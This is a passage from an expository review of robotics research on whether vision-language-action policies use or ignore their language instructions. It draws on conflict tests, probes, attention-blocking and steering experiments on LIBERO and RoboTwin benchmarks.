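If the scene fixes the goal, p(g | s) is 1 for that goal and 0 for the others, so a policy that ignores the instruction still has only the right behaviour in its mixture. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten goals are about equally likely given the starting scene, so such a policy in effect commits to one at random and is right about one time in ten.

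On every LIBERO suite, the first-frame classifier's accuracy was close to the goal-blind policy's success rate. In a plot of the goal-blind policy's visual features, the ten LIBERO-Object tasks form separate clusters, while a few tasks overlap in Spatial and in Long. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks fall into a single cluster.

On RoboTwin 2.0, removing the instruction raised success from 75.8% to 78.5% in the clean setting and from 73.4% to 76.1% in the randomised one. Chen and colleagues suggest that language may be slightly harmful when the scene already determines the task. Each figure comes from 5,000 trials, so the gap is probably too large to be chance variation between trials. But both settings test the same two policies, each trained once, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain it. Classifier accuracy also no longer tracks policy success here. The classifier identifies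 the task almost every time, yet the goal-blind policy fails in more than a fifth of episodes, so most of these failures must come from poor execution.

Training loss would have been a misleading measure of whether the instruction was redundant in this study. On LIBERO, the policy with language ended with a higher training loss than the goal-blind policy, although it succeeded far more often. An extra input can't raise the lowest achievable loss, so at least one of the networks had not reached its minimum. On RoboTwin, the two loss curves were nearly identical, as expected if the instruction adds nothing.

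### Swapping the instruction

Xie and Alanwar ran conflict tests on OpenVLA-OFT to see how a policy trained with the instruction responds to it. The tests were part of an experiment with 21,350 simulated episodes. Each conflict episode begins from a saved starting state of one task and stops when any task's success condition is met. They took the idea of swapping instructions from LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of counterfactual instructions.

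Another test degraded the instruction in steps to measure how much of it the policy needed. The robot received the original sentence, a paraphrase, the sentence with 30% of its words deleted, only its content words, a version with its letters replaced at random, or an empty string.

On LIBERO-Goal, the policy completed the instructed task in 97% of conflict episodes when given the original sentence or a paraphrase, 74% when given only the content words, and 67% when words were deleted. With random letters or an empty string, it completed the intended task in 10% to 13% of episodes, but only because it carried out a default task, such as turning on the stove, that sometimes happened to be the intended one. Each scene allows nine swaps, so a policy that always performed the same task would match 9 of the 90 combinations, or 10%.

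On LIBERO-Object, when the instruction conflicted with the scene's usual task, the same kind of policy completed the instructed task in 0% to 1% of episodes and the usual task in 97% to 100%. An instruction that clearly named another visible object had no more effect than random letters. This conflict can't be set up on LIBERO-Spatial because all its tasks share one goal. When the matching instruction was made unreadable, the policy still succeeded in 61% to 64% of Spatial episodes, nearly always on some tasks and almost never on others.

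These results come from separate networks, each fine-tuned on one suite. The Object network might have lost the ability to use language because nothing in its fine-tuning required it. Xie and Alanwar therefore repeated the test with one policy trained on all four suites. It followed 98% of swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal and none on LIBERO-Object. This policy could still use language, but learning to follow instructions where they mattered did not carry over to scenes where they were redundant. Other policies may ignore redundant instructions less completely, since π0.5 followed 28% of the swapped instructions on LIBERO-Object.

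### What the suite comparison leaves open

Xie and Alanwar describe their result as a correlation over three suites, and only two of those allow a conflict test. These two also differ in their tasks. LIBERO-Object has ten versions of picking up an item and putting it in a basket, whereas LIBERO-Goal includes opening a drawer, pushing a plate and turning on a stove.

A more serious difference is how familiar the swapped instructions are. On LIBERO-Goal, the policy has practised the instructed tasks in that layout, but on LIBERO-Object, the combination of scene and goal never occurred in training. Xie and Alanwar note that policies also fail to follow new kinds of instruction in a fixed layout, so failure on an unfamiliar instruction doesn't prove that a policy is ignoring the words.

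If the Object policy had tried to fetch the named item and missed, it would usually have completed neither task. Instead, it completed the usual task almost every time. This is good evidence that the layout determined what this policy did, but it doesn't show that redundancy is the only reason the two suites differ.

A stronger test would change only the redundancy. Xie and Alanwar tried this by painting a coloured square on the LIBERO-Goal training images to identify the task, but the policy still followed the instruction. The comparison therefore supports the information-theoretic account but does not show that redundancy alone causes a policy to ignore its goal.

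Results from another model family offer some support. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal for two versions of GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. The robot completed the newly instructed task in 92% and 96% of episodes. Jiang and colleagues had found that GR00T N1.7 mostly went for the original object when they changed the named target on LIBERO-Object. The two studies used different protocols but found the same contrast between suites.

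Most of these studies are preprints that have not been peer reviewed. All the comparisons between suites come from simulation and rely on a single benchmark, LIBERO, so a peculiarity of that benchmark could affect several studies at once.

### Deleting or garbling the instruction

Before these comparisons, two 2025 benchmark papers reported that VLAs largely ignore language. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, lighting and wording. Rewriting the instructions lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. The drop ranged from 14.0 points for a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites to 49.7 for the original OpenVLA.

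A small drop could mean that a policy understands many phrasings or that it doesn't use the words. To find out which, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. They also changed the target within a scene, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, and changed the success condition to match. Success fell to nearly zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. They conclude that the model behaves more like a vision-action model than a vision-language-action one.

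That conclusion is reasonable for LIBERO-Object but too broad for the whole benchmark. Fei and colleagues write that the empty instruction caused a significant loss only on LIBERO-Long, which they attribute to long tasks needing more guidance. Xie and Alanwar say that in the same experiment the policy lost most of its success on LIBERO-Goal. Their own tests support this, as do results from Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), cited by Jang and colleagues, in which OpenVLA-OFT and two other VLAs succeeded in at most 12% of LIBERO-Goal episodes with an empty instruction.

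The loss on LIBERO-Long doesn't necessarily mean that long tasks need the instruction. A policy trained with instructions has never received an empty one, so deleting the words can disrupt it even if it could have learned the task without them. Chen and colleagues' goal-blind policy lost at most 11.2 points on LIBERO-Long.

The results for π0 suggest how large this effect can be. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced every instruction to π0 with "do something". The table compares π0 with the two kinds of OpenVLA-OFT policy that Xie and Alanwar tested. Each entry is the percentage of episodes in which the policy completed the intended task.

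| Policy and instruction | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy per suite, unreadable or empty | 97–100 | 61–64 | Not tested | 10–13 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one policy for all suites, unreadable or empty | 100 | 82–86 | Not tested | 10 |
| π0, "do something" | 43.4 | 29.2 | 30.2 | 2.2 |

Object has the highest success and Goal the lowest in all three rows, as expected from how redundant their instructions are. But π0 failed in more than half of the Object episodes, even though the layout identifies the task. It may have learned to rely on the redundant instruction, or the unusual wording may have disrupted its movements. Only a conflict test could show whether the words also determine which object it picks up.

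*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives more striking examples, but they come from one task, in which the robot has to put salad dressing in a basket. When the instruction was "xxx" or a string of random letters, the robot made almost the same movements as with the original instruction. When the researchers replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper on the empty space where the bottle usually stood.

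The trials with the missing bottle show that the robot didn't check whether its target was present, but it may still have been following the instruction, because the words and the rest of the scene both indicated the usual movement. The trials with nonsense instructions are better evidence that the scene alone could trigger the task, but they didn't test what the robot does when the instruction and the scene conflict.

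In LIBERO-PRO's larger test of position, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the target had moved more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 never succeeded beyond about 0.4. These policies seem to have learned where to reach as well as what to fetch. The drop from over 90% success to zero that LIBERO-PRO reports after changes to positions or tasks therefore includes both failures to locate an object and failures to follow an instruction.

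### When there is no valid instruction

Success rates also may not show what a robot does without an instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, the scene alone doesn't determine the task, so a policy with no instruction could stay still, move aimlessly or attempt one of the tasks. Jang and colleagues tested six checkpoints (saved versions of trained policies) from the same 200 starting states. They counted a robot as not starting only if it touched nothing, completed nothing and kept its gripper within 5 cm of its initial position.

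With an empty instruction, every checkpoint started moving in every episode. The second numerical column below gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed any of the ten tasks. The last column counts only completions of the task that the starting state came from, as a standard success rate would.

| Checkpoint | Success with the normal instruction | Completed any task with an empty instruction | Completed the designated task with an empty instruction |
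|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 9.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 63.0% | 6.5% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 96.0% | 43.5% | 3.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 2.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |

All six policies score low without language, as the last column shows. π0.5 still completed a task almost as often as usual, but not one it had been asked to do. SmolVLA completed very little, yet it touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 episodes.

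With the instruction removed, the task a policy performed most often varied by checkpoint. π0.5, Fast-WAM and Evo-1 most often put the bowl on the plate, while the official GR00T most often put it on the cabinet. All of them saw the same 200 scenes, so the choice depended on the trained policy and not on the scene alone. Each policy's most frequent task stayed the same when the instruction was "do something" or "xxx".

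Jang and colleagues also gave the two GR00T checkpoints impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither ever stayed still, so the instruction could determine which task they did but not whether they did one. They completed one of the scene's ordinary tasks in 61% and 73% of episodes. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the fine-tuned checkpoint still completed a task 63.5% of the time.

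The training data probably explain this. Each recording pairs an instruction with a demonstration and ends when the task is complete, and some teams also delete the frames where the robot stands still. The correct response to every training input is therefore to act. A policy can learn to always act without checking whether the instruction is possible, just as it can learn the usual task for a layout without checking which object the instruction names.

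Jang and colleagues tried three ways to keep the robots still. One was to add "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction, which stopped none of the six checkpoints and reduced SmolVLA's success on normal instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.

The second method was a gate that compares the first movements a policy plans under the given instruction to those it plans under an empty one. If the two plans are nearly the same, the gate holds the arm still. For five checkpoints, it stopped at least 96% of episodes with an empty, neutral or nonsense instruction. With π0.5, it blocked 22% of normal instructions and let through 34% of episodes where the instruction was "xxx". The blocked instructions included the one for π0.5's default task, which is hard to distinguish from an empty instruction because both lead to the same movement.

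The third method fine-tuned GR00T on data that did include standing still. The researchers replaced 15% of the training instructions with empty, neutral or random text and set the correct action to no movement. In 1,800 test episodes with such inputs, the three policies completed no tasks, although the arms of two often drifted by more than 5 cm. But when the instruction named an absent object, all three still started acting in every episode and completed a task in 66% to 70% of them. The added examples had taught the policies to recognise text that doesn't look like an instruction, but not to compare a request with the objects in the scene.

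## Does the network fail to represent the goal, or represent it without using it?

When a robot picks up the wrong object, its network may not represent the object named in the instruction, or it may represent that object but base the action on other information. Researchers who looked inside several VLAs almost always found information about the instruction, but how much it influenced the robot varied with the model and the task.

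### Asking for a different object in the same scene

Jiang and colleagues ran their conflict test in all ten LIBERO-Object scenes, replacing the target's name with the name of each of the five other objects in turn. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future video frames. They then repeated the test on a real robot with the two VLAs, using six layouts of the same six objects. The table gives percentages of trials.

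| Policy | Went for the requested object | Completed the task with it | Went for the original object | Completed the task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Fast-WAM, simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
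| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

All four policies usually went for the original object, so learning to predict video did not solve the problem. The new name still had some effect. π0.5 completed the original task in 98.2% of episodes with the original instruction and in 69.5% with a new name, but only some of that drop came from episodes in which it went for the requested object.

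### What a probe can recover

To see whether the new name reached the network's internal activations, Jiang and colleagues used linear probes. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on all 60 combinations of scene and named object. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the positions of the instruction's words into a single vector x. The probe computes a score for every object,

scores = xW + b

and predicts the one with the highest score. The researchers fitted W and b on some combinations and tested them on others. The probes identified the named object almost perfectly, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned on robot data. A second set of probes identified the scene almost as well.

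Each object's name appears in six of the 60 combinations, so a probe tested on "pick up the milk" was trained on the same sentence with another scene and only has to recognise the sentence. The first result therefore shows that fine-tuning didn't erase the name, but not that the network connected the name to the right carton in the picture. The scene result is more informative because it shows that information from the image had reached the positions of the words.

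*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five VLAs in more than 420,000 episodes, mostly simulated. It reports that probes identify the category of prompt, such as normal, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy in every model, but its table of probe results gives this measure only for π0.5 (99.3%). For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, the table gives the accuracy of identifying the task, which a probe could also infer from the scene. Telling an empty prompt from a full one is also much easier than extracting the name of an object.

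Even a probe that identifies the goal perfectly wouldn't show that the policy uses it. In the linear model with two cues, the instruction "lift the cup" was too weak to change the action at the hob, but a probe on the two cues would identify the instruction every time. The probe would do equally well whether the goal weight were zero or large enough to decide the action, because the researcher trains the probe's weights separately from the policy's.

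### Tracing the instruction towards the action

A layerwise action lens shows whether the instruction affects the movement that a policy is preparing. These policies start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps, each of which passes through all the action layers. The lens applies the policy's own final readout to the activations of an earlier layer, which gives a provisional movement. Jiang and colleagues recorded one successful episode per model, then recomputed the planned movements with altered instructions. They kept the images, robot state and initial noise the same and did not carry out the new plans. At each layer and step, they measured

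D = average of (movement with the new instruction − movement with the original)²

In all four models, the planned movement generally changed least when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, more when it named another visible object, and most when it was a random sentence. The instruction therefore affected the plan, but D measures only how far the plan moved, not whether it moved towards the requested object.

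The attention analysis estimates where the action layers get their information. In a transformer, each action token receives a weighted sum of vectors from the other tokens. Jiang and colleagues added up the vectors from each source token across all layers and used the length of the sum to measure that token's contribution. In π0.5, instruction tokens made up 25.6% to 27.9% of the total on LIBERO, 9.7% on the real robot and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. In GR00T N1.7, the shares were 18.5% to 23.4%, 13.5% and about 12%. Images or the robot's state contributed more than the instruction in every setting.

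These shares don't reliably measure how much the instruction matters. On RoboTwin, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success by about a third, even though instruction tokens had a share of only 1.7%. A small contribution can still change a movement. Information from the instruction can also enter the image tokens first, and this method then counts it as visual.

Jiang and colleagues also show one case in which they changed the target from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. The attention from the target's name to the image stayed on the tomato sauce, and π0.5 picked up the tomato sauce. We would expect this if the network failed to connect the new name to its object, but it is a single example.

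### Fine-tuning reorganises the instruction around the scene

Fine-tuning could make the object's name less prominent in the network's representations without erasing it. Jiang and colleagues plotted π0.5's instruction representations in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. Before fine-tuning, instructions that named the same object clustered together. Afterwards, they clustered by scene in the middle layers, though they still clustered by object in the first layer and weakly in the last.

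To quantify the change, they broke the representations before and after fine-tuning into the same 12 components. For each component, they calculated how much of its variation the scene explains beyond what the object's name explains:

U_scene = R²(scene and name) − R²(name alone)

R² is the share of variation that a regression accounts for, and U_target is calculated in the same way as U_scene, but with scene and name exchanged. For all 12 components, U_scene rose and U_target fell at every layer analysed from the second onwards.

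*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren et al., 2026) compared representations across training stages with a different similarity measure and also found large changes in π0.5's text representations. In OpenVLA, however, the text representations stayed fairly stable and the visual ones changed more, so the shift in π0.5 may not be typical of VLAs.

A network organised around the scene might well choose its task from the scene, but Jiang and colleagues say their analyses don't establish a causal mechanism. A component can account for much of the variation without affecting the action.

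### Changing the prompt

Showing that a policy uses the goal requires changing something and observing what the robot does. Grant and colleagues first changed the prompt. With an empty prompt, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of LIBERO-Object episodes but only 5.8% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. X-VLA, a model with about one billion parameters, succeeded in 60% and 10%, respectively. When the prompt named the wrong object, X-VLA still succeeded in 60% to 90% of Object episodes and 4% to 10% of Goal episodes, and GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 50% and 0%.

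Grant and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the models use the prompt only when they can't determine the goal from the scene. SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, is an exception. It succeeded in 89.2% of LIBERO-Object episodes with the correct instruction and in none of 500 with an empty one, even though the layout identifies the task. On Meta-World, an empty prompt lowered its success rate from 85% to 82% on easy tasks and from 62% to 41% on hard ones. Grant and colleagues treat the hard tasks as visually ambiguous, but those tasks could also be more sensitive to any disturbance.

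When told not to do a task, π0.5 still completed it in 29 of 30 episodes, compared with 26 of 30 under the normal instruction. The rest of the instruction may still have influenced the robot, because it named the usual task.

Grant and colleagues also found that the object's name had no significant effect on where π0.5's arm ended up, and concluded that the policy needs a name to begin but doesn't use it to decide where to go. That conclusion is plausible for LIBERO-Object but too broad, because in Li and colleagues' experiment with two bowls, π0.5 reliably went to the other bowl when the instruction changed at the first step.

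### Restoring the goal without an instruction

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues provides the best evidence that policies can use their goal representation. They replaced each instruction with a meaningless string of equal length, and π0.5 completed the chosen LIBERO-Goal task in only 12 of 150 episodes. Then, in one layer of the vision-language model, they overwrote the activations at the instruction's positions with the average activations from runs with the real instruction. Success rose to 137 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 when the model received the real instruction.

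Adding a single direction to the activations was enough for the policy to complete 113 of 150 episodes. It completed 6 with a random direction of the same size and 2 with an edit taken from another task. The effect therefore depended on the content of the edit, not just on disturbing the network.

Similar edits raised success from 3 to 93 of 100 episodes in GR00T N1.5 and from 2 to 50 of 90 in X-VLA. In SmolVLA, tested on LIBERO-Object, they raised it from 0 to 44 of 50. They had almost no effect in OpenVLA-OFT, where success went from 6 to 8 of 30.

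The experiment also shows that a probe can be misleading about where a network uses information. In π0.5's vision-language model, a classifier identified the goal most accurately at layer 13 (76.4%). Yet edits at layers 9 and 13 failed in a pilot, while edits at layers 2 and 5 worked. By the later layers, this information may already have moved from the instruction tokens to other tokens.

These edits supplied a goal that the policy could already carry out, with no competing instruction. Most of the tests also used LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks share a scene that isn't tied to any one of them. The tests show that the goal representation can determine which task the policy performs, but not that it could override the layout in LIBERO-Object.

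### Cutting the connections

Shi and colleagues blocked attention between groups of tokens, which prevents information from passing directly between them. The table gives π0.5's success rates in percent, with 200 episodes per suite.

| Blocked connection | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 | 93.5 |
| From instruction to action | 96.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 39.0 |
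| Between instruction and image | 11.5 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
| Both of the above | 10.5 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| From image to action | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the LIBERO-Goal column, π0.5 still chose the right task when the action tokens had no direct access to the instruction, but fell to about chance when the instruction and image couldn't exchange information. The instruction therefore seems to act by changing the image tokens, which the action tokens then draw on. This route would explain why the edits worked only in early layers. It also suggests, contrary to Shi and colleagues' conclusion, that π0.5's reliance on the visual route doesn't limit the role of language.

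Blocking a connection can reduce success for reasons other than the loss of the information it carries. On LIBERO-Long, blocking only the exchange between instruction and image reduced success to zero. Blocking the instruction from the actions as well raised success to 71.5%, so the isolated instruction must have been disrupting the movement.

The results for OpenVLA are harder to interpret. It never succeeded on any suite when Shi and colleagues blocked access to the text while it generated actions, but this doesn't show that it needs the instruction to choose its task. The text also includes a fixed template, and because it comes after the image, its tokens may carry visual information that the policy needs.

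### Replaying activations and isolating features

Grant and colleagues also replaced activations in the action expert, the part of π0.5 that produces movements. They recorded activations from its last two layers while the robot did one task, then wrote them into the same layers while it did another. The robot's movements followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Random activations of the same size did not have this effect; the movements were closer to the recorded task about half the time.

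The result held on a real arm, which switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials. Without the replay, it went to the object's new position.

Grant and colleagues interpret this as a motor program tied to fixed coordinates. However, the replayed layers are so close to the output that copying them may amount to copying the movement. The experiment shows that these layers hold a particular movement rather than a general idea such as "pick up the toy", but it gives little evidence about whether the instruction or the scene selected that movement. The evidence from other models is weaker. For GR00T N1.5, the share that followed the recorded task was 57.0% by one measure and 6.7% by another.

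Sparse autoencoders rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and researchers then look for features that match a concept such as "bowl" or "open". Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of these autoencoders. Removing a single concept feature made no difference for 28% of concept-task combinations in SmolVLA, 54% in π0.5 and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. In those cases, the policy may not use the feature, or other features may carry the same information.

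Some features carried goal information that the policy could use. A direction built from 32 features in π0.5's vision-language model restored the chosen task in 64 of 150 episodes, compared with 74 for the full direction at the same layer.

An autoencoder can also score well on reconstruction while losing information the policy needs. When Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over its 50 action tokens before reconstructing them, the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, despite a reconstruction score above 0.95. Reconstructing each token separately kept the success rate at 81.3%. Averaging probably removed the differences between successive moments of the movement.

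### A goal that training didn't require can still matter

On RoboTwin 2.0, a goal-blind policy did as well as one trained with instructions, so the instruction was redundant there. Yet every policy that Jiang and colleagues tested on it did worse when they replaced the instructions with random sentences. π0.5's success rate fell from 72.8% to 48.9% in the clean setting, and Fast-WAM's fell from 91.8% to 38.8% in the randomised setting. Replacing only the nouns did less damage, with π0.5 falling to 60.3% in the clean setting.

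These results are compatible because unfamiliar text can disrupt a policy that could have learned the task without instructions, as happened with empty instructions on LIBERO-Long. The policies that Jiang and colleagues tested had received a matching instruction in every training example. Depending on the instruction did not increase their training loss, so training put no pressure on them to become insensitive to it.

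The same effect can occur in the two-cue model. A goal-blind version puts a weight of 1/3 on the scene cue and fits the data perfectly. So does the version trained on both cues, with weights of 0.3 on the scene and 0.1 on the goal. Suppose a random sentence gives the goal cue an unfamiliar value of −5 in a scene where the correct output is 1. The goal-blind version still produces 1, but the version trained on both cues produces 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the output controlled how far an arm reaches, the arm would stop well short of the kettle.

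Jiang and colleagues measured success only on the original task in these trials, so the drops don't show whether the words changed which task the policies attempted or only disrupted their movements.

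## Is a redundant goal input always ignored?

OpenVLA-OFT ignored the redundant instruction on LIBERO-Object. In other experiments, policies followed a redundant instruction almost perfectly, followed it some of the time, or used it to recall where an object had stood during training.

### A coloured square that identifies the task

Xie and Alanwar tried to separate redundancy from the other differences between the LIBERO suites. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model twice on the same 428 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations. For one run, they painted a coloured square near the corner of every main-camera image, with a different colour for each task. For the control run, they left the images unchanged.

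The square made the instruction completely redundant, because a policy could have learned which task each of the ten colours indicated and ignored the words. But this redundancy was not enough to make the policy ignore its instruction. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy completed the instructed task in 92% of 450 episodes, compared with 93% for the control. Removing the square during testing, or changing it to match the instruction, made a difference of at most 5 percentage points.

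The square had little effect even when the instruction was unreadable. The policy then completed the task indicated by the square's colour in 7% to 8% of episodes, compared with 3% to 6% for the control. So the policy had learned almost nothing from the square, rather than learning a strong link between colour and task that a clear instruction outweighed.

Xie and Alanwar attribute this to OpenVLA's earlier training on other robot data, which had already taught it to act on instructions. The instruction could therefore lower the loss before the network learned what the colours meant. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers are slow to name the colour of green ink when it spells "red", but the word doesn't slow children who can't read yet.

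In the linear model with two cues, a head start was enough for the goal to outweigh a square cue three times as large. With a bigger head start, such as a goal weight of 0.9 after pretraining, the same square cue would end up supplying only 9% of the output.

The experiment doesn't show that this happened. Xie and Alanwar tested only the finished policies, so nobody knows which cue lowered the loss first. They also had no run in which the square was the only cue, so the network might have failed to learn it even without competition from the instruction. The square covered less than 2% of the image, and the policy's second camera, on the robot's wrist, didn't show it. Training lasted 15,005 steps and used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

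The head-start theory also has to explain why OpenVLA relied on the layout instead of the instruction on LIBERO-Object, where it began with the same experience of instructions. Xie and Alanwar answer that the vision encoder already represents the layout. That is plausible, but the theory could explain either result unless someone measures each cue's head start before training. Unlike the square, the layout also helps the policy pick up the objects.

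### A policy that follows neither cue reliably

Xie and Alanwar repeated their conflict tests with a public version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO. On LIBERO-Goal, it followed 97% of the swapped instructions, the same rate as OpenVLA-OFT. On LIBERO-Object, where OpenVLA-OFT had almost always completed the scene's usual task, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of conflict episodes, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

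The instruction also mattered more to π0.5 than to OpenVLA-OFT when nothing conflicted with it. With unreadable instructions, π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Object was 62% to 72%, while OpenVLA-OFT's was 97% to 100%. Both policies had learned from demonstrations in which the layout identified the task, so redundancy can't explain the difference.

Xie and Alanwar conclude that π0.5 still gives the redundant instruction some weight, and that this causes failures when the cues conflict. The 42% fits that conclusion if the policy mixed two movements and completed neither, but the policy might instead have moved confidently to a third place. A count of completed tasks can't distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't record where the arm went.

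### Following the instruction to the wrong place

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs, including TurboVLA and π0-FAST. In LIBERO-Object training, every target stands at one of two fixed positions. The researchers chose five scenes, asked for an object other than the usual target in each, and recorded where the gripper first closed. The gripper could go to the usual target's place, the place where the requested object had stood in training, or the requested object itself.

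The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each destination.

| Policy | Place of the scene's usual target | Requested object's place in training | Requested object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 83.5 | 15.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| π0-FAST | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
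| π0.5 | 18.0 | 78.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The first three policies followed the scene. The π models usually went to where the requested object had been in training, even though something else was now there. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut, in which the policy chooses its destination from the instruction and neglects where the image shows the object to be.

Here the redundancy is reversed. In training, the words "alphabet soup" always went with one position, so a policy could use the instruction to pick the position without locating the soup. There were only two positions, so one bit from the instruction was enough.

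A standard success rate can hide whether a policy ignored the instruction or responded to it but still failed. *APT* reports 0% success for π0 after changes to LIBERO's layouts and requests, and takes this as confirmation that training the language model and the action module together leads to visual shortcuts. But on LIBERO-Object, changing the instruction changed where π0 moved the gripper, so it failed there for a different reason.

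The shortcut can also look like success. In a separate test with one new request in each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, π0 and π0-FAST reached the requested object in every episode when asked for the soup and in none for the other nine requests. The soup probably stood at its old position in that scene. The same shortcut could explain some of the 42% of episodes in which Xie and Alanwar's π0.5 completed neither task, but they didn't record where it grasped.

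Moving the target without changing the instruction is a less informative test of which cue a policy follows. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the target with another object, the five policies other than π0.5 first closed the gripper where the target had been in 796 of 800 episodes. Either the instruction or the rest of the scene could have led them there. π0.5 went to the old location in 121 of 200 episodes and to the moved target in 42.

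*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* provides independent evidence that policies recall familiar behaviour. It labelled 381 episodes of π0.5 with altered scenes or instructions. In 69%, the robot repeated the original task, did another task from training, or combined the two, and it moved incoherently in only 4%. A second person labelled 117 of the episodes and mostly agreed. GR00T N1.7 showed these kinds of familiar behaviour in 73% of episodes.

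The policies used vision to adjust their movements, but not to choose which object to grasp. When the researchers shifted a target by 10 cm, π0.5 adjusted its reach. When they swapped the target with another object and then shifted both, it tracked the wrong object in all nine trials, because that object was near the target's usual place.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 sometimes reached a moved target, so it may have been able to find the object but usually failed to act on what it found. Zhang and colleagues tested this by blocking attention along two routes. In the grounding pathway, image tokens read the instruction and action tokens then read the image tokens. In the direct pathway, action tokens read the instruction themselves.

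Each condition had 200 trials with the target moved. The success count includes all five tasks. The count of reaches excludes two of them, because in those tasks the target had moved to the other position used in training, and the policy might have gone there only because it had learned to during training.

| Blocked pathway | First closed on the moved target | First closed at its old place | Completed the task |
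|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The same instruction had opposing effects through two pathways. The policy needed the grounding pathway to reach a moved target, but the direct pathway often sent the arm back to the target's old position. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition showed the same pattern. Reaches to the moved target fell from 35 to 0 without the grounding pathway and rose to 71 without the direct pathway.

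This conflict doesn't show up in familiar scenes. When the target was in its usual place, π0.5 reached it in 199 of 200 episodes even without the direct pathway. Shi and colleagues had also found that blocking this pathway did little harm on three of the four LIBERO suites. Moving the target shows that the pathway can be harmful, whereas these results alone would suggest only that it is unnecessary.

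Zhang and colleagues tested what the direct pathway carried by letting the action tokens read a different instruction from the one the image tokens read. In the alphabet-soup task, the gripper first closed at the soup's old place in 29 of 50 episodes when the action tokens read the soup instruction. When they read another object's instruction or none, this fell to 9, and reaches to the soup rose from 21 to 41. In the orange-juice task, the gripper went to another object's old place in 16 of 50 episodes when the action tokens read that object's instruction, and in none when they read the juice instruction.

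The shortcut doesn't seem to depend only on the object's name. Blocking the action tokens from reading the name, but not the other words, left the number of reaches at 30. Other instruction tokens may carry the same information, since they can exchange information with the name and the image. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues caution that blocking these pathways doesn't fully separate finding an object from recalling its place.

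Neither block made π0 reach a moved target in the main experiment. Its behavior when it failed looked like π0.5's, but there was little sign that π0 could find the named object in its new position.

### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned these findings into Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), which changes how π0.5 generates movements without retraining it. At each step in refining a movement, the policy predicts a velocity v, which determines the next change. PSG also predicts the velocity with each pathway blocked, which gives an estimate of that pathway's effect:

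v_grounding = v − v(grounding blocked)

v_direct = v − v(direct blocked)

It then replaces v with

v + 5 · v_grounding − v_direct

PSG removes the estimated direct effect and amplifies the grounding effect. To estimate the grounding effect, PSG blocks only the main camera's access to object names. It leaves the gripper's opening and closing unchanged.

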